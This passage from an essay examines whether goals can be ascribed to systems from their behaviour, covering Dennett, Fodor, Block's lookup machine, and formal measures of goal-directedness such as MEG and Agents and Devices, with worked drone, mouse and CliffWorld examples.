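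*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (2019) requires an interpretation of a physical system to hold for what could have happened as well as what did. If the abstract machine would have responded differently to a different input, the physical system must too. A rock interpreted as playing a game fails this test, because it would have behaved the same way whatever moves its opponent made. For a drone interpreted as delivering a parcel, changing the address on the parcel should change the flight.

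Together these requirements rule out many perverse goals. Someone might insist that the drone wants to keep every parcel and explain each delivery as a mistake, saying that it took this doorstep for its own shelf and that garden for a storeroom. Each new explanation makes the code-book longer. But length is a matter of degree, and the requirement doesn't set a point at which a goal stops being real.

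In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2021), Millhouse also questioned whether a simple model of a system's behaviour is good evidence of a matching pattern in the system. Two programs can sort lists by different methods and produce the same output, so even a perfect summary of the output doesn't show which method produced it. The drone's flights are enough to test an interpretation that only has to cover its actions, but an engineer would have to look inside the drone to test whether something there corresponds to the desire to deliver.

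## Must something inside the system correspond to its goal?

An engineer who opened up the delivery drone might find a component that stores the address and steers every flight towards it, or might find nothing that matches the goal the neighbour ascribes to the drone. Dennett thought that finding nothing would not prove the neighbour wrong. Near the end of *True Believers*, he separated two empirical claims that he thought many people confuse. The first is that behaviour contains a real pattern that observers can describe in terms of beliefs and desires. The second is that the brain contains another real pattern, with roughly the same structure, which produces the one in behaviour. He considered the first confirmed beyond doubt, and the second a reasonable hypothesis that might turn out to be false.

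People can doubt the claim about the brain and still accept the claim about behaviour, because the evidence for the claim about behaviour is a record of successful predictions. If someone has predicted a friend's behaviour well for years, those predictions would still have been correct even if neuroscientists found nothing in the friend's head that looked like separate beliefs. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, repeats a well-known example of Dennett's, a chess computer described as thinking it ought to get its queen out early. An opponent can plan around this habit, yet the program may contain no instruction about the queen. It might give high scores to positions in which its pieces attack many squares, and moving the queen out early often leads to such positions.

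Dennett also distinguished an easy and a hard answer to the question of why the intentional stance works. For people, the easy answer is that evolution has designed them to believe and want roughly what they ought to. The hard answer would describe the machinery, and in 1981 nobody could give it. A behaviourist in the tradition of B. F. Skinner would say that "she wants ice cream" is shorthand for a long history in which eating ice cream was rewarding. Dennett replied that even if this were true, it would explain very little about how the machinery works.

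### Fodor's inner sentences

Jerry Fodor answered with the language of thought hypothesis, on which each belief is a state of the brain with parts that correspond roughly to the words of a sentence. Someone who believes that the dog chased the cat has an inner sentence with parts for the dog, the chasing and the cat, and could rearrange the same parts to believe that the cat chased the dog. Fodor took reasoning to be a physical process that turns some inner sentences into others according to their structure, much as a computer manipulates symbols.

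Dennett reports one argument for the view that something inside a system must correspond to its goal. People's behaviour is noisy but shows some order, which Fodor explained by a cleaner pattern in the brain. He thought that without such a pattern, people would learn nothing about reality from the pattern they think they see in each other.

Another argument starts from the limits of the brain. Dennett observed that when engineers ask slightly more of a system, such as recognising ten per cent more words, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude. The brain somehow avoids this combinatorial explosion, since it has a finite number of cells but can learn new words and theories almost without limit. It must therefore use some compact system of reusable parts. Human language is such a system, since a speaker with 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs can form 100 million simple sentences.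 Dennett summed up the argument as "what else could it be?", because language is the only such system anyone knows.

He thought this was a good reason to pursue the hypothesis, and he expected some loose version of it to be right. But a lack of rival ideas doesn't prove a theory, and he noted that every detailed model of an inner language up to then had itself run into combinatorial explosion. The argument is weaker now because language models handle an enormous variety of sentences using networks in which nobody installed sentence-like symbols, although training may have produced something that works like them.

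### Bars that nobody drew

Dennett answered the argument from order with the second set of dot pictures in *Real Patterns*. A program drew the bars in the first set, but in the second, which looks much the same, the bars emerged from majority votes among neighbouring dots. Someone who inferred from the visible bars that there must have been perfect bars underneath would be right about the first set but wrong about the second. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had made a similar point about Aristotle's account of practical reasoning, which sets out an action as the conclusion of an argument. She thought the account would be absurd as a description of what goes through people's minds, but that it correctly describes an order present whenever people act intentionally.

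If there are no inner sentences, something else must explain why beliefs seem so definite. Dennett and Paul Churchland suggested that speech makes them seem that way by putting graded states of mind into separate words, a distortion Dennett had already noticed. Churchland compared a spoken sentence to a one-dimensional projection of a four- or five-dimensional solid.

Dennett admitted that a close observer can tell the two kinds of picture apart. When a program draws the bars, their edges nearly always fall at exactly the tenth column, the twentieth and so on. More edges are off by one column when the bars emerge from majority votes. Fine tuning could make these errors rarer, but Dennett's argument didn't depend on that. He held that even someone with strong evidence about which process made a picture could reasonably ignore the difference and describe the picture as bars.

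That is true for predicting the bars, but not for predicting the exceptions. Suppose one drone steers by a stored address, while another has only a large set of habits that training has tuned to end at the right door. Both deliver parcels, and both can be described as having the same goal. But an error in the stored address would send the first drone straight to the wrong house, while the second might wander on a street unlike any in its training. Dennett's pictures show that order in behaviour doesn't require matching order inside, but the internal difference can still affect how a system fails.

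### A machine that answers from a list

A harder challenge comes from systems that seem to behave in the right way but have far too little inside. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block attacked the view that intelligence in conversation is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not being clever. He imagined programmers listing every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's remarks all make sense. The list would be very long but finite, because English has a finite number of words. To make the answers convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

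A simple machine stores the list. When a questioner types sentence A, the machine randomly picks a conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. If the questioner then types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence. It will give a sensible answer whatever the questioner types, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". He argued that programmers could in principle build a robot in the same way. If its senses had limited resolution, it could receive only a finite number of sequences of sights and sounds in a given time, and the programmers could list a response to each.

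Block wrote about intelligence, but his machine is also a counterexample to a purely behavioural account of goals. Suppose Aunt Bertha dislikes silly questions and wants to get back to her garden. An observer could predict the machine's replies by ascribing that desire to it. The ascription would be much shorter than the list, so it would describe a real pattern, and by Dennett's criterion the machine would want to get back to the garden. The machine also casts doubt on the lesson he drew from the enriched thermostat, that versatile behaviour requires a rich internal organisation, because it has an enormous memory but uses it in about the simplest way possible.

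One reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block discusses an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and a conversation lasts 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The machine can save space by storing a branching tree with only one reply to each remark. The number of branches then depends only on the questioner's 50 sentences, which gives 10⁷⁵⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ particles, so a machine that used one particle for each entry would run out of particles at the sixth question.

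Block answered that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He added that physics might allow more storage than people think, if matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible, and that a more limited machine might get by with a small vocabulary and a few conversational tricks, since real people get bored and stop listening. But he accepted that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

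Dennett had raised the point about size himself when he responded to an early version of the paper at a 1978 conference. He proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that avoids an exponential explosion. Block replied that this concedes his main point, since it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He also thought the condition was unclear. A sufficiently large list might meet it if postponing the explosion for long enough counts as avoiding it. If the explosion must be avoided altogether, people might fail too, because human brains may also only postpone it.

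### Whose intelligence is it?

Block also faults the machine because all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. Critics could object that the same is true of any programmed machine. Block replied that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would reach its own answers, even if programmers had given it those methods. When the list machine makes a pun, by contrast, one of its programmers has already thought of that pun.

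He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant play is no evidence of his ability. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because a wider test would expose the man. His play would collapse as soon as one grandmaster left the room, whereas no question typed within the hour would expose the list machine.

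In a note, Block dropped the appeal to the programmers. He said that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its information processing is so elementary. The reply that the intelligence lies elsewhere therefore doesn't help an interpretationist, since the accidental machine has no intelligent author.

The reply about size helps with actual systems, because anyone who meets a machine that converses well for an hour can be sure it isn't reading from a complete list. But Dennett claimed that being predictable in the right way is *all there is* to being a believer, and that claim has to cover possible systems too. His defenders can accept that the list machine wants to get back to the garden, or add that a system must generate its behaviour rather than look it up.

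The added condition is more plausible, and it requires a smaller concession from interpretationists than it might seem to, because it excludes one kind of mechanism without requiring a component that corresponds to each goal. Block himself insisted that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from human ones. His machine may be a counterexample to a purely behavioural criterion, but it doesn't support Fodor's claim about the brain.

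### A body run from Mars

In a 1983 passage that Byrne quotes, Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body with no brain, controlled by a computer on Mars. The computer holds a vast but finite number of rules stating what a typical human would do, given each possible past history and present stimulation. The body behaves exactly as a person would. Peacocke called it "just a Martian marionette" and held that it has no beliefs or desires.

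If a Martian were choosing each movement, the goals would plausibly be the Martian's, and an interpreter who knew about the arrangement would ascribe them to the Martian. In Peacocke's story, however, the computer controls the movements. Byrne argues that its distance from the body and the Martians' evil intentions are misleading details. He thinks that shrinking the computer to the size of a brain and putting it in the skull ought not to change anyone's opinion of the body's mental life. Without those details, the example is Block's robot again, and the same replies apply. The problem of size is even worse here, because the computer needs a rule for every sequence of things the body might see, and a single black-and-white picture of 900 dots, no bigger than one of Dennett's frames, can take about 10²⁷¹ forms.

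Byrne also points out that interpretationists can consider more than behaviour. They can imagine an ideal interpreter, whose judgements match the truth about what a subject believes, and let this interpreter know any inner facts that would count against the subject's having beliefs at all. Byrne notes that Dennett didn't think the interpreter needed to look inside. But Dennett did allow that inner facts could count against an interpretation. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, quotes him as accepting that "a much too simple mechanical explanation", once confirmed, disconfirms an elaborate account in terms of beliefs and desires.

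### What a general agent must contain

Block's and Peacocke's machines do very little processing, but their lists contain a lot of information about how the world works. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a precise link between such information and what an AI agent can do. They showed that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate world model, which they define as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state will lead to a given next state.

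The proof assumes a simple environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and probabilities that never change, where some series of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent can observe the state completely and never chooses at random. It receives a goal, which may be a sequence of steps to complete in order or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

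For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. Here δ is the agent's failure rate, so an agent with δ = 0.1 has at least 90% of the best possible chance of success. The agent doesn't have to satisfy any axioms of rational choice.

Richens and colleagues recover the probabilities by giving the agent choices and watching what it does, without looking inside. Suppose a gust pushes the drone off a certain landing pad on 20% of its attempts, and an observer wants to find this number. The observer tells the drone to attempt the landing ten times and to choose between two goals, being pushed off at most r times or more than r times. The drone's first action must show which goal it has chosen. When r is 1, "more than one" is the better choice, with a 62% chance of success. When r is 2, "at most two" is better, with a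 68% chance. A drone that chooses well will therefore switch goals as r goes from 1 to 2, and the observer can infer from this that the typical number of failures is two in ten.

A less competent agent may switch at a slightly different point, so the estimate has an error. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, then:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the gust, with P = 0.2, the largest possible errors are:

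| Depth of goals, n | Failure rate δ = 0.1 | Failure rate δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.189 | 0.566 |
| 101 | 0.060 | 0.179 |
| 10,001 | 0.006 | 0.018 |

At a depth of 11, an agent with the high failure rate reveals almost nothing about the gust. At 10,001, even that agent must contain a fairly accurate estimate of the gust's probability. For rare events, though, the error can still be large compared with the probability itself. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover the probabilities, even roughly, from an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next step, so the need for a world model comes from pursuing goals over several steps.

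The method was tested on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption about competence. The average error was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and to environments that they can't fully observe. For agents that act at random, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. Cifuentes also showed that the agent only needs to handle simpler goals, with two alternative sequences.

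The theorem is about models of the world, not stored goals. The observer supplies the goals and uses them, together with the agent's policy, to work out what the agent's environment is like. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the agent has any goal of its own, or that some part of it would represent one. Richens and colleagues also caution that they have not shown that an agent uses its world model to plan. Their result holds for any internal design, so a giant list that met the conditions would contain a world model too. This supports part of what Dennett said about the thermostat, because versatile behaviour limits what a system can be like inside. But the information the system must contain needn't come in separate pieces that match its beliefs.

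### Why an interpretationist would still look inside

Even if having a goal doesn't consist in having a certain inner part, a system's inner workings can explain why the pattern in its behaviour exists and whether it is likely to continue. Bennett imagines an animal that people have seen get food by running, swimming and climbing. He asks why anyone should expect it to dig, which nobody has seen it do, when digging becomes the only way to get food. Evolution may have kept a collection of mechanisms in the animal's ancestors because they brought in food, or the animal may learn from experience which movements bring food. Without an explanation like these, its earlier successes might be a coincidence and would be no guide to what it will do next. Similarly, the first twenty answers from the accidental version of Block's machine might suit Aunt Bertha perfectly, but someone who knew only those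 answers and how the machine arose would have no reason to expect the next one to make sense.

A system's inner structure can also be evidence for or against ascribing a goal to it. If an engineer finds an address stored in the drone, and changing it sends the drone to a different house, the neighbour has a better reason to expect deliveries on streets the drone has never flown along. If the engineer finds only a recording of last week's turns, the neighbour should expect the drone to fail when a crane blocks the route. Researchers run similar probing experiments on neural networks.

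The engineer still has to look at the system's behaviour to know what the stored number represents. Dennett argued that people first find that the intentional stance works on a thing, and only then try to interpret some of its inner states as representations. He thought a state could be a representation only because of its role in regulating the behaviour of a system the stance works on, so the same digits on a memory chip connected to nothing would not represent a destination.

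A realist can reply that this role in steering the drone is itself an inner fact, and that having the goal consists in that fact. Realists and interpretationists would still disagree even if the drone with a stored address and the drone with only trained habits behaved alike in every possible situation. The realist would say that only the drone with the address has the goal of delivering parcels. The interpretationist would say that both have it, but would still want to know which drone was which, because real mechanisms that differ so much seldom behave alike everywhere.

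## Can the fit between a goal and behaviour be measured?

Dennett's criterion tells an observer to find the goal that best predicts what a system does. Applying it to an AI system requires a way to score the predictions, and any scoring method has to address the triviality objection, which is that whatever a system does, some utility function makes that behaviour optimal. If the delivery drone circled a lamp-post all afternoon and then flew into a pond, it would perfectly maximise a utility function that gives one point to that exact sequence of movements and nothing to any other.

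McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, turned this objection into a theorem. They pair a system's policy with an imaginary environment that signals whenever the system succeeds, and which represents what an observer takes the system to believe and want. The observer may attribute that environment to the system if no other policy would have a better chance of succeeding there at least once. For every policy that never chooses at random, there is an environment in which that policy is the only best one. The observer can construct it by supposing that any departure from what the system actually does would make success impossible. McGregor and colleagues call the result a kind of "no-go theorem", because it means that being optimal for some goal doesn't distinguish agents from anything else.

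A utility function that is zero everywhere is an even simpler goal that also fits any behaviour, because an agent that is indifferent to every outcome cannot make a wrong move. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, trace this point to the beginnings of inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer from an agent's behaviour what it is maximising. But indifference gives an observer no reason to expect one action over another, so a measure that rewards only predictions better than chance will give it a score of zero.

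The goal of circling the lamp-post and hitting the pond is harder to exclude because it fits every movement exactly. One way to exclude it is to penalise complex goals, since a goal that lists every movement is as complex as the record it is supposed to explain. Another is to limit what goals may be about, for example to where the parcels end up.

### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) penalises complexity when comparing two ways of describing a system. A device description directly specifies the system's response to each input. An agent description consists of a goal and a prediction that the system will usually do whatever best serves that goal.

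Three of Dennett's examples show how the comparison works. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws describe it better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which Orseau and colleagues used the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network can play well without looking ahead, just by reacting to the board. But a device description would be mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short.

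The calculation starts by giving each kind of description a probability of one half. Within each kind, simpler hypotheses get more of the probability, so that a description ℓ bits long might get a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Each hypothesis then assigns a probability to the actions the system actually took. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the result:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

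M_agent is the average probability of those actions under the agent hypotheses, weighted by each hypothesis's prior, and M_device is the same average for the device hypotheses.

The weights are difficult to choose. A single program could turn any goal into a device description by working out the best action at each step. So if only length counts, a device description can never be worse than an agent description by more than the fixed length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for long calculations. But agent hypotheses aren't penalised for the calculations their planning requires, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty on complex goals, to 2^(−2ℓ). The theory doesn't require a factor of two rather than three, and a different factor could change the result in close cases.

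They tested a simpler version on a triangle that they moved around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypotheses were that the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons but sometimes made mistakes. The device hypotheses were rules for choosing the next move from the last move and the kind of cell in front, such as "turn right at a wall". With 24 possible situations and four moves, there are about 280 trillion such rules. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each description assigned to the triangle's path, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Lower numbers are better.

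| What the triangle did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The 6.9-nat difference on the direct trip means odds of about 940 to one that the triangle is an agent. The wandering trip gave odds of nearly 100,000 to one, even though the triangle took almost twice as long as it needed. The balloon on that trip was hard to reach, so a triangle without a goal would have been unlikely to get there at all.

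The triangle that changed goals counted as an agent only because the agent hypotheses allowed for such a change. When each agent hypothesis was limited to one goal, its score rose from 30.3 to 92.1 (lower is better), and the device description scored better.

The formula gave a 92% probability that the random triangle was a device. But guessing among four equally likely moves would have taken only 138.6 nats, so both descriptions did worse than guessing, which in Dennett's terms means there was no pattern to find. The formula divides all the probability between agents and devices, so a system can count as a device even if no device description fits it.

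The experiment didn't test the triviality objection, because the experimenters chose the four goals themselves and none was perverse. The model of mistakes is also crude, because it treats them as occasional random moves. An average chess player who loses to a grandmaster is trying to win, but the player's mistakes come from not seeing far enough ahead and don't look random.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid listing goals by asking how many goals a policy serves well. Suppose someone makes one set of policies by picking reward functions at random and finding a good policy for each, and another set by picking policies at random. On their measure, a policy is goal-directed to the extent that it is more likely to come from the first set. Almost any policy is optimal for some contrived reward, but few are optimal for a wide range of rewards.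 Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart in 10,000 randomly generated environments with ten states each. The most useful clue was whether a policy chose actions that kept it in the same state. Optimised policies did this less often and tended to go to states from which they could reach more of the other states.

### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, limited what goals may be about. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better than chance a utility function predicts a system's choices. The researcher first decides which of the system's choices to predict and which outcomes the utility function may depend on. The researcher then needs to know what a system pursuing that utility function would do, without assuming that the system pursues it well.

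To find out, MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility that the system could achieve. For each one, they pick the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect. This is the principle of maximum entropy, which tells a forecaster to assume nothing beyond the stated facts. For a single choice, the resulting policy is:

π_β(a | s) = exp(β·E[U | a, s]) / Σ_a′ exp(β·E[U | a′, s])

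Here π_β(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, and E[U | a, s] is the expected utility of doing so. The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions and makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β is the rationality parameter. When β is zero, all actions are equally likely. As it increases, the best action becomes more likely, and when it is negative, worse actions are more likely than better ones. Policies of this form are called soft-optimal. A similar formula covers a series of choices, where each action's value also depends on what may happen later.

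The score of a policy π for a utility function U is:

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ_D ( ln π_β(D | s_D) − ln(1/n_D) ) ]

For each decision D, the first term is the logarithm of the probability that the soft-optimal policy assigns to the system's action in situation s_D. The second is the logarithm of 1/n_D, the probability that action would get from a uniform guess among the n_D options. The formula adds up the differences, averages the total over the system's behaviour, and uses the β that best predicts that behaviour.

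MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a corridor. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see which. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Let the utility be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The soft-optimal policy then goes towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)), which equals 0.8 when e^(2β) is 4, so β = ln 2, or about 0.69. The average logarithm of the probability is:

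0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 = −0.50

Guessing would give ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.19 nats. The same calculation gives the scores of other mice:

| Trips towards the cheese | Best β | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |

A score of 0.19 nats is 0.28 bits, exactly what knowing about the bars would save on each dot in a version of Dennett's frames with 20% noise. For a simple choice like this one, MEG measures how real the pattern is in Dennett's sense, except that it doesn't count the bits needed to state the goal.

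The mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores as high as the one that finds it 80% of the time. This makes sense if the question is whether the mouse's success rate is an accident, since failing that often takes as much skill as succeeding that often. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this result can make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance.

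Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and it shouldn't, because utilities have no natural scale. Levine sets out John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical theorem that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change what the agent prefers. If the cheese is worth +2 and its absence −2, the best β for the 80% mouse halves to 0.35, and the predictions stay the same. An older method that MacDermott and colleagues adapted has no adjustable β. With β fixed at 1, the average log-probability for a perfect mouse is −0.13 when the utilities are ±1 and −0.018 when they are ±2, so the mouse would seem more strongly directed at the cheese merely because the utilities were larger.

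The lowest possible score is zero, for a policy that chooses at random or a utility function that the system cannot affect. The highest is the sum of ln n_D over all decisions, so it depends on the size of the problem. A mouse that makes ten such choices can score up to 6.9 nats. This is ten times the maximum for a mouse that makes one choice because the observer has ten times as much evidence, not because the mouse is ten times as keen on cheese.

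A researcher who doesn't know what a system might be pursuing can calculate the score for a whole class of utility functions and take the highest. If only the cheese matters, there are three to try, because the mouse can like it, dislike it or not care. In larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust the network to predict the behaviour as well as possible. This search can miss the best utility function, so the result is a lower bound on the highest score.

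### Walking near a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, avoiding a cliff along the top row. On 30% of moves, wind blows it an extra square upwards. It gets 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else.

One experiment used policies that were deliberately made worse by making them depart from the best action some of the time. One score was then calculated for the game's reward and another for the best utility function the search could find.

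| How often the policy erred | Score for the game's reward | Best score found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall almost to zero, as they should for a policy that acts nearly at random and so isn't directed at anything. More surprisingly, at an error rate of 10%, the best utility function found scored about ten times as high as the reward that the policy mostly maximised. One likely reason is that a measure of fit depends on its model of mistakes as well as on its list of goals. A soft-optimal policy makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while these policies were as likely to err beside the cliff as anywhere else.

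In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to two, three and four.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the game's reward | Best score found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the game's reward fell by about half, with a slight rise at the end, although every policy earned as much reward as possible. When many policies do well at a task, doing well at it is weaker evidence that a policy is directed at it. The best score found stayed high throughout. (With one goal square it was lower than the score for the game's own reward, a sign that the search had missed the best utility function.)

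The best score stayed high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares and ignores the others. A utility function that rewards only those nearest squares predicts the policy's moves more precisely than the reward the policy was built to maximise does.

A drone example shows the same effect with simpler numbers. Suppose a drone can land on any of eight spots outside a building, four of which are landing pads, and it always chooses the pad beside the gate. The goal of landing on any pad gives each pad a probability of one quarter, so it scores ln 8 − ln 4 = 0.69 nats. The goal of landing on the pad beside the gate scores ln 8 = 2.08 nats. The narrower goal gets the higher MEG score even if the drone's makers rewarded it equally for all four pads.

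That may be the right answer for someone who wants to predict where the drone will land tomorrow. The narrower goal also passes the test that Suñé and Martínez proposed for real patterns, because the detail about the gate improves the prediction. But the drone might use another pad if someone parked a van beside the gate, and a score based on days without a van can't show whether it would. Two goals that predict the same choices in every case tested get the same score.

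### What the score depends on

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. If the utility function may refer to the system's own actions, the triviality objection applies in full, and every policy that never acts at random gets the highest possible score. They therefore think it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. If the variables leave out something the system is strongly directed at, its score will be misleadingly low. The score also depends on how finely the researcher divides up the outcomes. They conclude that a low score shows only a lack of evidence for a goal in the chosen variables.

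The score also depends on the situations in which the system acts. If the cheese is always on the left, a mouse that always turns left scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that looks for the cheese and goes to it. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the first mouse's score drops to zero, while the second's stays the same. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move leads them to spend the rest of their time in different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a system's true goals may be those that still predict its behaviour when someone deliberately changes its surroundings, but they left that test for future work.

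Researchers can't calculate the score from records of what a system did alone. They also have to run other policies in the same environment to find out what those would achieve, and in a complicated environment this may take too much computing. The experiments ran on a laptop, but CliffWorld has only 40 squares.

### Which cheese does the mouse want?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples are meant to show that MEG gives strange results. In one, the mouse searches a grid with no cheese. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in no matter which way it goes. Every policy is equally good in these cases, so random wandering is also optimal.

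These examples are weak objections to MEG. If nothing the mouse does affects its utility, MEG predicts that it will act at random, and the score is zero for any behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measure may cover some of these cases, but they object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours count as equally directed at the cheese. That is true, but a measure of evidence should give this result, because an observer can't learn whether a mouse likes cheese by watching it in a place without any.

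Their objection about the grain of goals (how specific they are) is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece or any piece, to eat it now or keep it for later, or only the protein in it. A tennis player may want to win the match, or to win it by a certain margin. For any goal with several conditions, there is another that adds one more, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell which of the two a system has.

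An experimenter can often tell two such goals apart in a particular case. To find out whether the mouse will settle for cream cheese, the experimenter can offer it some. MEG will score the two goals differently once the mouse faces a choice where they would lead to different actions. But the experimenter has to think of the distinction first, and the possible distinctions are endless. In CliffWorld, for example, the best-fitting goal was narrower than the one the experimenters had in mind. The objection shows that no measurement can identify *the* goal of a system out of every goal that anyone could describe, but it doesn't show that comparing two stated goals on stated choices is subjective.

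Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the calculation assumes a single agent in an environment without goals. In their example, two mice on the grid watch each other. If one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to judge whether the other is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's, so the causal diagram contains a loop. Game theory can deal with such loops by looking for sets of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only its own, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

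This is an obstacle to measuring the goals of AI agents that work in large groups, but a quantity can be objective even if it takes too long to compute. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves warn that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent. An observer can also simplify the calculation by treating the second mouse as part of the first one's surroundings and recording how it reacts, but the predictions will be poor if the second mouse changes its strategy.

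Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve these problems. They trained up to 1,000 very simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different settings can serve the same goal. The experiment is weak support for such a broad claim. Networks that sort points into two groups hardly have goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure might be due to the kind of classifier they used.

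Their conclusion is more moderate than their title. They say a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and they accept that such scores can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the scores in suitable settings. They would rather watch AI systems act in realistic simulations, where an observer can see, without first defining a system's goals, whether it persists or responds to norms.

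### How much is up to the observer?

Abel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, also hold that whether something is an agent depends on the observer's choices. They start from a standard definition of an agent as something that is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to serve them. They argue that each of these conditions requires a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

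An observer has to draw a boundary to separate a system from its surroundings. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick in a person's hand could count as part of the person or part of the world. The observer also has to choose which causes to include in the model to judge whether the system is the source of its own actions, and which changes in behaviour count to judge whether it adapts. A rule that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change of output counts, but fixed if only a change of the rule does. The observer also needs some principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones, because even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be said to have the goal of setting it to 20°.

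The choice of causes has already been a problem for a formal test. MacDermott and colleagues describe an algorithm by Zachary Kenton and others that finds agents in causal models by looking for things that adapt when the workings of their environment change. The researcher has to label some variables as "mechanisms", and the algorithm finds an agent in the mouse and cheese example only with those labels.

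McGregor and colleagues' framework seems to leave even more to the observer, because one system usually has many permissible combinations of goals and beliefs, which may have little in common. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they question whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents by their behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues tried to do.

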